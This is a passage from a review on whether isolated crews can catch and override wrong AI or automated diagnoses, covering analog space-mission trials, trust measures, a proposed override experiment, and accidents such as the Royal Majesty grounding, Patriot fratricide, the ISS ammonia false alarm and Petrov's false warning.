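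Simulated missions also involve little danger. HERA's staff watch over the crew's health and safety, and the two architects in Greenland had two huts to retreat to. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* cites the men's unchanged stress hormones, sleep patterns and reported stress to conclude that the 105-day Moscow mission was not a very strong source of stress. The men who enjoyed their autonomy on that mission had nothing to fear from a wrong decision. Astronauts might enjoy the same freedom less if they had to decide what to do about a failing air scrubber.

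Constant observation affects what people admit to. Before Mars-500, each crew member took a test of how strongly he tended to present himself favourably. Five scored between 56 and 81 out of 100, and one scored 25. The man who scored 25 reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, while three of the others reported none in all 74 weekly questionnaires. He may have been the only unhappy crew member, or the only one who admitted to being unhappy. The findings about sleep are more trustworthy than those about mood because it is harder to skew the results of wrist monitors and alertness tests. A crew that knows researchers are listening might also check an AI more carefully than it would in private.

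Because crews in simulated habitats are not in danger, researchers studying oversight can let them act on an AI's wrong diagnosis, even to the point of shutting down a healthy machine, to see whether they notice the error. Doing this on a real spacecraft would be irresponsible.

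## AI assistants tried inside isolated crews

Most trials of AI in simulated space missions have examined whether an assistant helps the crew and whether the crew likes it. Researchers have tested a tool that diagnoses faults, a language model that answers questions, an AI companion and scheduling software. The results provide little evidence about overrides, because no published account describes a crew receiving a diagnosis that the researchers knew was wrong.

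### Help with diagnosing faults

Daphne-AT, built at Texas A&M University, comes closest to the AI in the scrubber example. It reads live life-support measurements, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, and alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range. Most of its advice comes from a knowledge graph, a database that links components to their possible faults and each fault to a repair procedure. Selva, Josan and colleagues built the graph largely from procedures used in the HERA habitat, as they explain in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*. Daphne suggests likely causes and displays the procedure, and the crew does the repair.

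The virtual assistant Daphne helped beginners fix more simulated spacecraft faults in less time and with less reported mental effort. In *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2025) had 12 graduate students each work alone in a computer simulation of HERA, where they tried to fix five faults with Daphne and five without it. The students' overall awareness of the situation did not change significantly when they used Daphne.

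Experienced people gained less from Daphne. It made no significant difference to how long engineers, pilots and other professionals took to fix faults during 45-day HERA missions, according to Texas A&M Engineering. Selva thinks this was partly because they had more training and more practice with both Daphne and the faults. The sample was also so small that the study could have missed a real benefit. In *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, Josan (2024) counts 16 people in four missions, although the university's account mentions eight crews of four. After the first of the four missions, Selva and colleagues had reported significant improvements in all results so far, which is a reason for caution about early findings from a single crew.

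If assistants mainly help beginners, their advice will have the most influence on the people least able to judge it. On a crew of four, such a person might be the doctor repairing a pump while the engineer sleeps.

The version of Daphne in HERA could not use the crew's own observations, so an astronaut who smelled smoke could not add that to the diagnosis. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, also report that they dropped the spoken interface because speech recognition worked much worse in the habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. They were developing a version that would ask for help when the readings fitted two causes. For example, if the cause could be either a clogged filter or a faulty sensor, Daphne would ask someone to look at the filter. A similar check could settle the disagreement between the engineer and the AI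 in the scrubber example.

A newer prototype, described in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026), separates actions that gather information from actions that change the spacecraft. A language model can question the crew or send a robot to take pictures and readings, but other software ranks the possible causes of an anomaly. The crew must approve any change to the spacecraft, except for safety measures approved in advance. The system also distinguishes a sensor that found no ammonia from one that failed to take a reading, a difference that a tired crew might overlook.

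The prototype completed one demonstration from alarm to repair, using a simulated ammonia reading. It could give a crew independent evidence against a wrong diagnosis, but its investigation might look so thorough that the crew would approve whatever it proposed. Lopez-Francos and colleagues have not yet measured how people perform with it and suggest doing so in habitats such as CHAPEA.

*Staying Alive* (Bhatia, Schirm and colleagues, 2024) compared help from an AI with help from outside. The crew of the AMADEE-24 simulated Mars mission maintained a simulated photobioreactor, a tank of living organisms that can support a crew's air supply. They worked with no help, with an AI chatbot, with a support centre whose messages took ten minutes, or with both. The workshop abstract gives no results. The comparison could show whether a crew performs as well with a chatbot as with distant experts,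 but unless the chatbot made mistakes, it could not show whether the crew would catch them.

### What the trust scores mean

Josan also reports how much people trusted Daphne in each setting. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Setting | People | Average trust score | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 12 | 30.67 | 2.83 | 24 to 37 |
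| HERA, working alone | 16 | 25.95 | 3.03 | 19 to 32 |
| HERA, working as a crew | 16 | 30.60 | 3.14 | 24 to 37 |

The scores come from a questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, in which people rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven statements are favourable (for example, that the system is reliable) and five are unfavourable (for example, that it is deceptive). We cannot tell from the scores whether people trusted Daphne a lot or a little, because Josan's summary does not say how the answers were combined. A score of 30 would be low if the unfavourable ratings were reversed and all the ratings added up, which gives a range of 12 to 84, but high if the unfavourable ratings were subtracted from the favourable ones, which gives a range of −28 to 44.

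The scores also do not establish that trust differed between settings. The gap between the laboratory and people working alone in HERA is 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be chance. The individual and group scores in HERA come from the same people, which makes the overlap between their intervals less informative. The difference between those two scores would be statistically significant if their correlation were about 0.75 or more, but Josan does not report the correlation.

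Even a real rise in trust would not show that working together caused it. In the first HERA mission, each person first worked alone on six faults, using Daphne for three of them, and the crew later tackled six harder faults together. By then everyone had used Daphne. Trust might have risen because people knew the system better, because they needed it more for hard problems, or because they discussed it. Reversing the order for half the crews would help separate these explanations.

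Trust scores for a language model called Harmony are even easier to misread. Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, tested it with seven people who spent two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah. The participants asked it aloud about preset situations, such as a teammate's dislocated shoulder or a broken water supply. The questionnaire's "trust" scale measured whether people thought their data was safe, while a separate scale measured whether the information seemed reliable.

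Users found Harmony more attractive over time, and its average rating for attractiveness reached 2.18 by the end on a scale from −3 to 3. They also felt less in control and found its answers less trustworthy, although all the averages stayed positive. A crew could therefore enjoy using an AI more each week and still grow more doubtful of it. Crew members who supervise an AI need that doubt, provided they direct it at the answers that deserve it.

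The participants' confidence in Harmony's answers does not seem to have tracked their quality. It averaged about 66%. They gave its advice on purifying water the lowest quality rating, 1.86 out of 5, but reported 69% confidence in it. They rated the quiz questions it invented at 4.36 but reported only 58% confidence in them. Across all 15 situations, average confidence and average quality had a correlation of about −0.5, whereas well-calibrated confidence would rise with quality. The evidence is weak because it comes from seven people rating quality by their own impressions, but a crew with this pattern would tend to check the better answers and trust the worse ones.

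Hilgers and colleagues cannot attribute the changes to isolation. The first session was in a tutorial room a week before the mission, and the last was outdoors, with participants tired and wearing spacesuits. The questions changed too. Harmony ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models, so its answers are a poor guide to the quality a crew would get today.

People can highly trust an easy-to-use program without seeing it handle hard cases. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy* (Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski), 31 people used NASA's scheduling program, Playbook, in a laboratory and rated their trust in it at 5.94 out of 7. Trust was higher among people who found the program more attractive (correlation 0.69) or more efficient (0.64). The program worked reliably throughout, so nobody had a reason to lose trust in it. Marquez and colleagues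 recommend improving usability to build trust. This carries a risk for oversight, because a pleasant display might raise trust in a diagnosis without making it more accurate.

### Company from an AI

Research on AI companions for isolated crews has barely begun. *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space* (2025) searched 3,390 records for studies of technology that might improve people's mood in isolation. It found 19 on virtual reality and none on AI.

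A companion called COSMIC is being tested at the LunAres Research Station, a simulated space habitat. It has an animated face, remembers earlier conversations and can guide people through spacewalk procedures. In *COSMIC*, Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (2026) plan to have up to 30 people use it for at least 20 minutes a day on 14-day missions. The researchers will compare these participants with people from earlier missions elsewhere, so differences between the crews or habitats could be mistaken for effects of the companion.

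In pilot data, average loneliness fell from 40.4 before the mission to 36.6 after it, and stress fell from 18.4 to 17.0. The pilot had no comparison group, and people may have felt better simply because the mission was over. The number of participants is not stated, but the averages and spreads of several ratings are consistent with five people giving whole-number answers.

The pilot participants rated COSMIC 4.40 for friendliness but only 2.20 for trustworthiness, so they did not treat friendliness as proof of reliability. That might change over months. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues expect the combination of emotional conversation and practical guidance to build trust, but comforting conversation is not evidence that the spacewalk instructions are correct.

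### Changing the plan

HERA's scheduling studies provide the best record of isolated crews using a power to make changes. *Promoting Crew Autonomy in a Human Spaceflight Earth Analog Mission through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, Shelat and Karasinski, 2022) describes the four missions of Campaign 6, each of which had three phases. For the first week, the crew had to follow the timetable. For the next eight days, it could move many activities if mission control approved. For the last 30 days, it could move them freely, and mission control stepped in only when a change broke a rule, such as two people needing the same exercise machine at once.

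*Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025) reports from preliminary data that the crews moved about one in four of the activities they were allowed to move. About half the moves were of 30 minutes or less. Some crews and some roles made many more changes than others, and neither age nor personality explained the difference. So crews will adjust a plan when it takes a few clicks and nobody objects. But a human planner made the original timetable, and rejecting an AI's diagnosis during an emergency is a much bigger step.

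The last two crews also had software aids. One marked the times when an activity would break a rule, and the other suggested how to fix a timetable that already broke one. People with the aids worked 20% faster and broke 33% fewer rules, but only eight people had them and neither difference was statistically significant (Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez, 2025, *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*). A crew could reject the suggested fixes, so a record of which ones people accepted, and whether those were good, would be a simple first measure of oversight.

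None of the 25 people who answered a survey by Anderson (2026) wanted a spacecraft's AI to make decisions entirely by itself, and they regarded a human override that is always available as essential. The survey, reported in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, went to a specialised group of 123 people, and most of those who replied had been astronauts or taken part in simulated missions. Respondents would accept more risk from an AI in scientific experiments than in life support or navigation.

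None of the 25 respondents supported full autonomy, but the true share in favour could still be as high as 11%, even if the respondents were typical. They may not have been, since people with strong opinions about AI had more reason to answer. The respondents also wanted AI to be close to perfect in the most serious situations, but the laboratory experiments on complacency suggest that such an AI would make its users less likely to notice when they need to override it.

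### What the trials left out

| Study | Was the AI wrong? | Did anyone measure overrides? | Was outside help cut off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne in HERA | No errors reported | No | No, messages took up to 5 minutes each way |
| Harmony | Users rated some answers poor, but nobody checked their accuracy | No | No, the model itself ran over an outside link |
| COSMIC pilot | Not reported | No | Not reported |
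| HERA scheduling software | No errors reported | Only changes to a human planner's timetable | No, control reviewed or monitored the changes |
| *Staying Alive* | Not reported | Not reported | Support centre absent in two of the four conditions |
| Anderson's survey | Hypothetical | Opinions only | Hypothetical |

Tests of explanations have a similar gap. *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) compared diagnoses with and without reasons, and proposes that reasons could make crews more likely to follow the advice. This helps only when the advice is right. A good explanation should also help people reject wrong advice, which researchers can measure only if their tests include wrong advice.

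### The missing experiment

An experiment to fill these gaps would need an isolated crew, an AI that is sometimes wrong, and control over whether the crew can appeal. Four people could live in a habitat for 45 days and face about one simulated fault a day, which an AI would diagnose, usually correctly. The crew could consult mission control and get an answer before the deadline for a random half of the faults, and the link would be down for the rest. The controllers should not know which diagnoses are wrong, because that would make them better advisers than any real control team.

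The measurements should show at which of the five steps each attempted override ends. The software could log which readings each person opened, and whether the crew accepted, rejected or ignored the advice, as it did in Gall and Stanton's air traffic game. Recordings would show who objected. Before the crew talked, each person could privately write down how likely they thought the AI was to be wrong. If the engineer wrote 70% and then said nothing, the override failed at the step of speaking up. Because the question might prompt doubts, the researchers should ask it for only some of the faults.

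Researchers would also need to count how often the crew rejected correct diagnoses, since a crew that rejected everything would catch every error. Asking crew members each week to estimate the AI's error rate would show how their trust in it changed, and wrist monitors would show who was short of sleep. A second set of crews that did the same tasks but went home each night would separate the effects of isolation from those of losing outside help.

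The main obstacle is the number of crews needed. Suppose crews override 60% of wrong diagnoses when they can appeal and 40% when they cannot, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 95 independent wrong diagnoses in each condition. But responses from the same crew resemble each other. If the correlation between any two is 0.2, ten wrong diagnoses given to one crew provide less information than four independent ones. The experiment would then need about 54 crews, half of them able to appeal. HERA scheduled the four missions of Campaign 6 over about a year, so at that pace the experiment would last more than 13 years.

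Giving every crew both conditions is far more efficient, because each crew then serves as its own comparison. The number of crews required is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × 2*v*(1 − *r*)/(*kd*²),

where *v* is the variance of a single yes-or-no result (0.24 here), *r* is the correlation within a crew, *k* is the number of wrong diagnoses per condition and *d* is the difference to detect. The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. With *r* = 0.2, *k* = 5 and *d* = 0.2, the formula gives 15 crews, and a correction for small samples raises this to about 17. That is still more than the 13 crews in HERA's Campaigns 4 to 6, which provided 52 of the people in the study by Bell and colleagues. The formula also assumes that an appeal helps every crew equally, and if it doesn't, the experiment would need more crews.

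Ten wrong diagnoses in about 50 faults is an error rate of 20%. Laboratory experiments have used the same rate. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, for example, 40 of 200 recommendations were wrong. On a 45-day mission, however, an error every few days would keep reminding the crew to check the diagnoses, so the researchers might not see the complacency they were looking for. With two wrong diagnoses per crew, one in each condition, the error rate would be a more realistic 4%, but the researchers would need nearly 80 crews.

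Longer missions ease this conflict. At one fault a day, an AI on a 378-day mission like CHAPEA's could give ten wrong diagnoses and still have an error rate below 3%. Those errors would be spread over months, so the crew would have time to get used to the AI between them. But NASA has run only two CHAPEA missions so far. It would be more practical to first measure how being able to appeal to someone outside affects many ordinary teams, then plant the same few errors in every suitable habitat mission and polar winter stay and combine the results.

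## Accidents and alarms in small crews at a distance

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest substitute is the record of accidents and near misses. In four cases, the people on duty had to decide whether to believe a machine that was wrong. None of the cases involved a modern AI or a team that had spent months in isolation, but investigators and participants have described the events in enough detail to show which of the five steps of an override worked and which failed.

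### A day and a half off course

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About an hour later, it lost its GPS signal because an antenna cable had come loose. It sailed on for 33 hours before running aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

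*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (US NTSB, 1997) reconstructs the voyage. Without a satellite signal, the GPS receiver estimated the ship's position from its speed and compass heading, a method called dead reckoning that ignores drift caused by wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second and then showed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot's software did not recognise the receiver's signal that its data were invalid, so the map on the console kept showing the ship on its planned track.

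The autopilot also had a loud alarm, meant to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. But the autopilot made that estimate by dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions drifted together and the alarm stayed silent while the error grew to more than 150 times the limit. This was a common-cause failure, because losing the satellite signal made the GPS position unreliable and also disabled the check on it.

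The officers' checks had the same weakness, because the positions they plotted on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required, came from the GPS receiver. Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, was working and would have shown the error. The ship drifted at an average of about half a mile an hour, so by the first midnight the two systems would probably have disagreed by about five miles, when the normal difference was a mile at most. The chief officer testified that he had compared them on the second afternoon and found them a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the error by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

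That evening, the chief officer expected a buoy that marked the entrance to the shipping lane. A target appeared on the radar at about the right time and place, but sun glare kept him from seeing what it was. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. He told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy but did not mention that he had not seen it, and the master did not ask.

The second officer took over at eight o'clock. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket, and later blue and white water directly ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. He did not see the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might have missed the buoy.

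The lookouts therefore noticed the evidence and reported it, although they did not say that the ship's position was wrong. The override failed when the second officer did not conclude that the display was wrong, and again when he misinformed the master, the one person with the authority and experience to investigate. The second officer had been standing watches alone for less than three weeks. The investigators did not establish why he misinformed the master, though a new officer might well prefer not to admit that he can't find a buoy. They ruled out fatigue because he had slept for about seven hours and taken a two-hour nap.

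The officers also had reasons to trust the system. It had worked well for three and a half years, and when the GPS signal had failed before, the loud alarm had usually sounded. They had come to treat silence as proof that the position was good. They had trained for only a few weeks, by watching colleagues and using the equipment in normal conditions. The manufacturer warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision as well.

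Outside help was within radio range. At 20:42, more than an hour and a half before the grounding, fishermen who had seen a cruise ship where such ships rarely went tried to call it. Their calls in English conveyed no urgency, and they discussed the ship's odd position among themselves in Portuguese. If the second officer heard them at all, he had no reason to think they meant his ship, because he trusted the faulty display, which put it about 17 miles from the position they gave.

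### Patriot crews in Iraq

The crews of US Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had very little time to find an error, whereas the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had more than a day. The Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In March, the Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radar. In April, it misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 fighter as a ballistic missile.

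Patriot operators see a "variety of icons on a screen" that represent the computers' conclusions about each object, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. In the Tornado's case, US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the aircraft and found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to the Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Register (2004), reporting on the British findings, describes the troops as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and lacking equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

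The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, looked beyond the individual crews and reported in its public summary that the identification signals performed very poorly and that training exercises had already revealed the problem. The Patriots were also operating among many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the war, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

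With so few enemies, even a reliable identification system produces misleading results. If one friendly flight in 100 had failed to answer the coded signal, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, so about 98% of the objects that did not answer would have been friendly. The software also used speed and flight path, which greatly improved the odds, and the two shootdowns amount to only about one per 20,000 friendly flights. But a crew that knew these numbers would still have had good reason to doubt a single alert.

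The Patriot missile system ran largely automatically, and the Defense Science Board found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot react fast enough. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers had practised mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

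A battery could ask its battalion headquarters for help, but that link was sometimes weak. Other radar systems might have identified the aircraft, but the military could not reliably combine their data. The board says a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It does not say how long the crews had to decide. For example, a missile flying at one kilometre a second from 50 km away would arrive in 50 seconds, leaving little time to ask for help even over a good link.

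The crew appears to have failed at the second step of an override, which is judging that the machine is wrong, though the board cautions that there are often too few data to determine exact causes. Someone may also have had doubts and kept quiet. The stakes were also unequal, because a crew that wrongly held its fire could be killed. If ten people in a battery valued the lives of two airmen the same as their own, they should hold fire only if they were more than 83% sure that the machine was wrong (10/12, by the formula from the dissent model).

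The board recommended giving operators more control. That would help only if they also had better information, because an operator who relies on the same failed identification signal as the software has little basis for disagreeing with the software.

### The ammonia alarm on the space station

On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the International Space Station indicated that ammonia, which can kill quickly, was leaking from the cooling system into the cabin. The station's software shut off the fans and closed the vents between modules to stop the ammonia from spreading. The six astronauts gathered in the Russian segment, which has no ammonia lines, and closed the hatch behind them.

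Samantha Cristoforetti described the day in her log for the European Space Agency (ESA). The crew was preparing to test the air when Houston called to say the alarm was false. Flight controllers had found nothing in the station's data to confirm a leak, and a computer fault seemed more likely. The astronauts went back and began to put their emergency equipment away. Then Houston ordered them to take shelter again, because the cabin pressure had risen slightly and a real leak was possible.

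This time the crew finished its tests and found the air in the Russian segment clean. Controllers spent the day comparing data from many systems and traced the alarm to a relay computer. Its error message disappeared when they switched the computer off and on again. In the afternoon, two astronauts wearing respirators went in first and found no ammonia in the air beyond the hatch. The wait lasted between nine and 11 hours, though NASA's accounts differ on the times.

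NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers* rightly presents the event as a success for mission control, but Cristoforetti's log also shows a risk in relying on outside help. Houston's first all-clear interrupted the crew's own test of the air and sent the astronauts back into a possibly poisoned cabin, and Houston soon reversed it. If the leak had been real, following that first answer could have killed them. A crew that appeals for outside help should still rely on its own measurements as well.

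A crew without a ground team could have managed the first hour just as well. Tobias and McMillan (2023) explain in *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* that NASA designs the initial emergency response to work without mission control, since an accident may happen while the station is out of contact. The astronauts memorise the first steps and can test the air themselves. They could also have sent two people through the hatch in respirators, as they eventually did, and might have found out whether there was a leak sooner than Houston allowed.

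A crew alone would have found the rest of the day harder. One of the station's two external cooling loops had shut down, so some equipment would overheat unless someone switched it off in time. NASA's *Station Managers Allow Crew Back In U.S. Segment* (2015) describes overnight work to restart the loop. Cristoforetti says that control centres in several countries planned which equipment to power down, while the crew had "very little to do, except waiting". Without that help, the crew would have had to protect the equipment, look for the computer fault and decide when to go back, all from behind a closed hatch. They would probably have survived, but they might have lost working equipment because of a false alarm.

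On a Mars mission with a 20-minute delay each way, Houston's first all-clear would have arrived more than 40 minutes after the alarm. Its correction would have been equally late, and a real leak would meanwhile have been filling the cabin. A sensible crew would therefore rely on its own air tests first.

The crew could also act on the alarm before knowing whether it was true, because moving behind a hatch protected them and was easy to undo if the alarm proved false. Venting the ammonia into space would have been much harder to undo, and Cristoforetti was relieved to learn that controllers had not done it, because it would have crippled the station for a long time. Tobias and McMillan point out that Orion, NASA's capsule for Moon missions, has a single cabin with about 2% of the station's volume and no clean module to retreat to, so its crew would have to deal with a toxic cabin while inside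 it. The scenario has since become a test case for onboard diagnostic software.

### Petrov's five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that monitored satellites for missile launches. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told the Sun Journal that some 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards his post. In less than five minutes, he decided that the warning was false.

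Five missiles seemed far too few for a surprise attack, and Petrov knew that the system had flaws. Ground radar showed nothing, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), although this was weak evidence at first because radar cannot detect missiles until they rise above the horizon. But Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, drawing on an interview he gave to the *Washington Post*, says that he decided largely on a guess, which he described as "a funny feeling in my gut". The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for a launch, and a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed, the broadcaster RFE/RL reports.

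Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says he decided not to report the warning to his superiors, against his instructions. The research institute Chatham House says he did pass it up the chain, as a false alarm. Peace Magazine adds that an alert had already gone to the general staff automatically. These accounts may be compatible if Petrov told his superiors about the warning but reported it as a malfunction, which gave them a reason to disbelieve it.

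Petrov was not the last safeguard, although he told the BBC that he knew nobody could correct his mistake if he had made one. Chatham House describes the likely next step as a preliminary command that would have made a launch order possible, and people above him would still have had to give that order. They might have recognised the error themselves, or they might have deferred to him, since Petrov believed that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it". His judgment was valuable either way, but the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence.

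The difficult step for Petrov was judging the machine wrong, and his technical background and knowledge of the system's weaknesses helped him do it. If the missiles had been real, he would have given his superiors bad advice by following the same gut feeling. According to RFE/RL, his superiors first praised him and promised a reward, but he never received it, and they later reprimanded him over his paperwork. His colleagues could have concluded that they might be punished for dissent even if they were right.

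### Comparing the four

| | *Royal Majesty* | Patriot crews | Space station | Petrov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine reported | Ship on its planned track | Incoming missile | Ammonia leak | Five missile launches |
| Contrary evidence | Loran-C, a missing buoy, lights and discoloured water | Mostly friendly traffic, unreliable identification signals | No confirming data, clean air tests | Too few missiles, nothing on radar |
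| Who could object | Watch officers, lookouts, master | Battery crew, battalion headquarters | Crew and flight controllers | Petrov, his staff and his superiors |
| Outside help | In radio range, but nobody asked | Weak links and little time | Continuous | Superiors in contact, who had received the same alert |
| Time to decide | 33 hours | Probably very short | 9 to 11 hours | Under 5 minutes |
| Override | Failed at judging and at informing the master | Apparently failed at judging | Held, with the ground judging and the crew confirming | Held, partly by guesswork |

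The team with the most time failed and one with only a few minutes succeeded, so extra time does not help people who see no reason to use it. Independent evidence was not enough for the *Royal Majesty*'s officers, who had a working Loran-C receiver a few steps away but had stopped treating it as a check. On the space station, the emergency procedure required people to test the air whether or not they believed the alarm.

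The cases provide little evidence about fatigue or groupthink. Investigators ruled out fatigue on the *Royal Majesty*, and the available accounts do not show whether it played a part in the other cases. None of the accounts describes a close crew suppressing its doubts. Rank may have mattered on the ship, where a junior officer misled the master, but one conversation can't show how often this happens.

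### Why accidents cannot give a success rate

Accidents attract investigators, while crews who successfully override a machine usually just go back to work, so two failures and two successes do not show that crews catch half of all machine errors. Suppose that machines make 100 serious errors and crews catch 90, while the other ten cause accidents. If investigators write up all ten accidents but only one in 30 of the successes becomes public, the record will contain ten failures and three successes. Crews would then seem to catch 23% of errors instead of 90%.

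Some of these missing successes appear in the public report on the *Royal Majesty*, but only because the ship later ran aground. Its GPS had often given bad positions for a few minutes, and the officers had learned to recognise the problem and successfully override the autopilot by switching it to a mode that did not use those positions.

Secrecy hides other cases. American computers also produced false warnings of Soviet missile attacks in 1979 and 1980, some caused by tests and others by worn-out chips. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* published documents about these warnings only decades later, after the government declassified them.

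Needless overrides are even harder to count. An officer who distrusts a correct GPS position and slows the ship for ten minutes causes a short delay that no one investigates. Without records of such cases, researchers can't tell good judgment from blanket distrust. Hindsight also distorts the record, because investigators who know how a voyage ended can easily pick out the lights that mattered from everything else the lookouts reported that week.

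Accident reports are better for finding ways oversight can fail, such as the shared dead reckoning on the *Royal Majesty*, than for measuring how often it fails. To measure that, an operator would have to record every machine error and every override, including the harmless ones.

### Machines that give reasons

Nobody could question these machines about their output. The *Royal Majesty*'s display showed a position, the Patriot screen an icon, and the other two systems a warning. An AI that could explain its output might have prevented some of the errors. It could have told the ship's officers in a full sentence that no satellite signal had arrived since early afternoon, which would have been harder to miss than two small letters in another room. It could also have compared the GPS position with Loran-C. The NTSB thought that an automatic comparison with an alarm might have prevented the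 grounding, though it wouldn't have required AI.

The same ability could make a wrong answer more convincing. The second officer explained away the missing buoy by deciding that the radar had failed to pick it up. A conversational AI that relied on the GPS position could have given him that explanation, along with others for the red lights and the discoloured water. Each might have sounded reasonable by itself. Petrov thought five missiles were too few to be a real attack, but an AI asked to explain them could have suggested that they were the first wave.

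Older machines also tend to fail in ways that people can trace afterwards. Investigators found the loose cable, and controllers cleared the space station's false alarm by restarting one computer. A language model may give a different diagnosis when someone rewords the question, and its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. A crew could restart it and get a sensible reply without learning what had gone wrong.

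An explanation gives people more to check. If an AI cites rising cabin pressure as evidence of an ammonia leak, a crew can read a separate pressure gauge and test the air. The crew needs time and instruments to do this, and it has to check before everyone accepts the explanation and sees no need to. The space station crew had hours and a safe place to wait, but a Patriot crew with less than a minute could hardly have read the explanation.

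## Arrangements for remote and autonomous deployments

A crew needs enough time and an independent source of information to test an AI's explanation. How much of each the crew has depends on where it is and whom it can reach.

| Setting | Delay to outside help | Time before a serious fault does harm | Who may override | AI in use or planned, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-space craft | 4 to 22 minutes each way, with blackouts of about two weeks | Minutes (toxic air) to hours (lost cooling) | The crew, unless events move too fast for people | Fault diagnosis and a medical assistant, both in testing |
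| Lunar base | A few seconds there and back | Minutes to hours | The crew or mission control | Fault diagnosis with inspection robots, at the prototype stage |
| Polar station in winter | Seconds for advice, days to months for a person | Hours (lost heating) | The station leader | None reported in the studies of winter crews |
| Submarine | Hours or longer while it stays deep | Minutes (fire or flooding) | The commanding officer | Little public information |
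| Control room for uncrewed ships | None, but the link to the ship can fail | Minutes (collision) | The remote operator, while the link works | Ships that steer themselves under supervision |
| Military unit without a link | Until the link returns | Seconds to minutes | The operator or commander, within their orders | Systems that find targets or guide weapons |

The times before harm are rough estimates, but the delays in space are more certain. *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, by Mavrakis, Law and Shum, reports that a signal takes 4 minutes to reach a crew that has travelled for 90 days, and 22 minutes after 480 days. A submerged submarine can receive radio messages slowly, but it normally has to come near the surface to send one, which may reveal its position.

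Unlike an isolated crew, people who supervise uncrewed ships from shore can ask a colleague at once, but their override may never reach the ship. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, Josten (2026) warns that these operators can lose track of what the system is doing, make errors of omission and commission, and lose the skill to take over manually. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, considers military units the hardest case because their decisions are lethal and hurried, and soldiers may have little chance to ask anyone outside.

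A crew without a reliable link needs an AI that runs on the crew's own computers. Wang (2025) points out in *Space AI* that most AI development assumes fast communication and easy upgrades, while a spacecraft has little power or bandwidth and must run unaided for long periods. The prototype by Lopez-Francos and colleagues used local models, with a 26-billion-parameter language model sharing one small computer, an NVIDIA DGX Spark, with other models for speech and vision.

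If engineers on Earth find a flaw in such a model after launch, the crew may have to keep using the flawed version for a while. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 13 gigabytes, so sending a replacement at one megabit a second would take about 29 hours. A written warning, for example that the model misreads valve faults whenever the backup fan is running, would arrive far sooner. But somebody has to discover the flaw first, and tests on Earth may never reveal one that appears only under the ship's own conditions.

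### What the rules require

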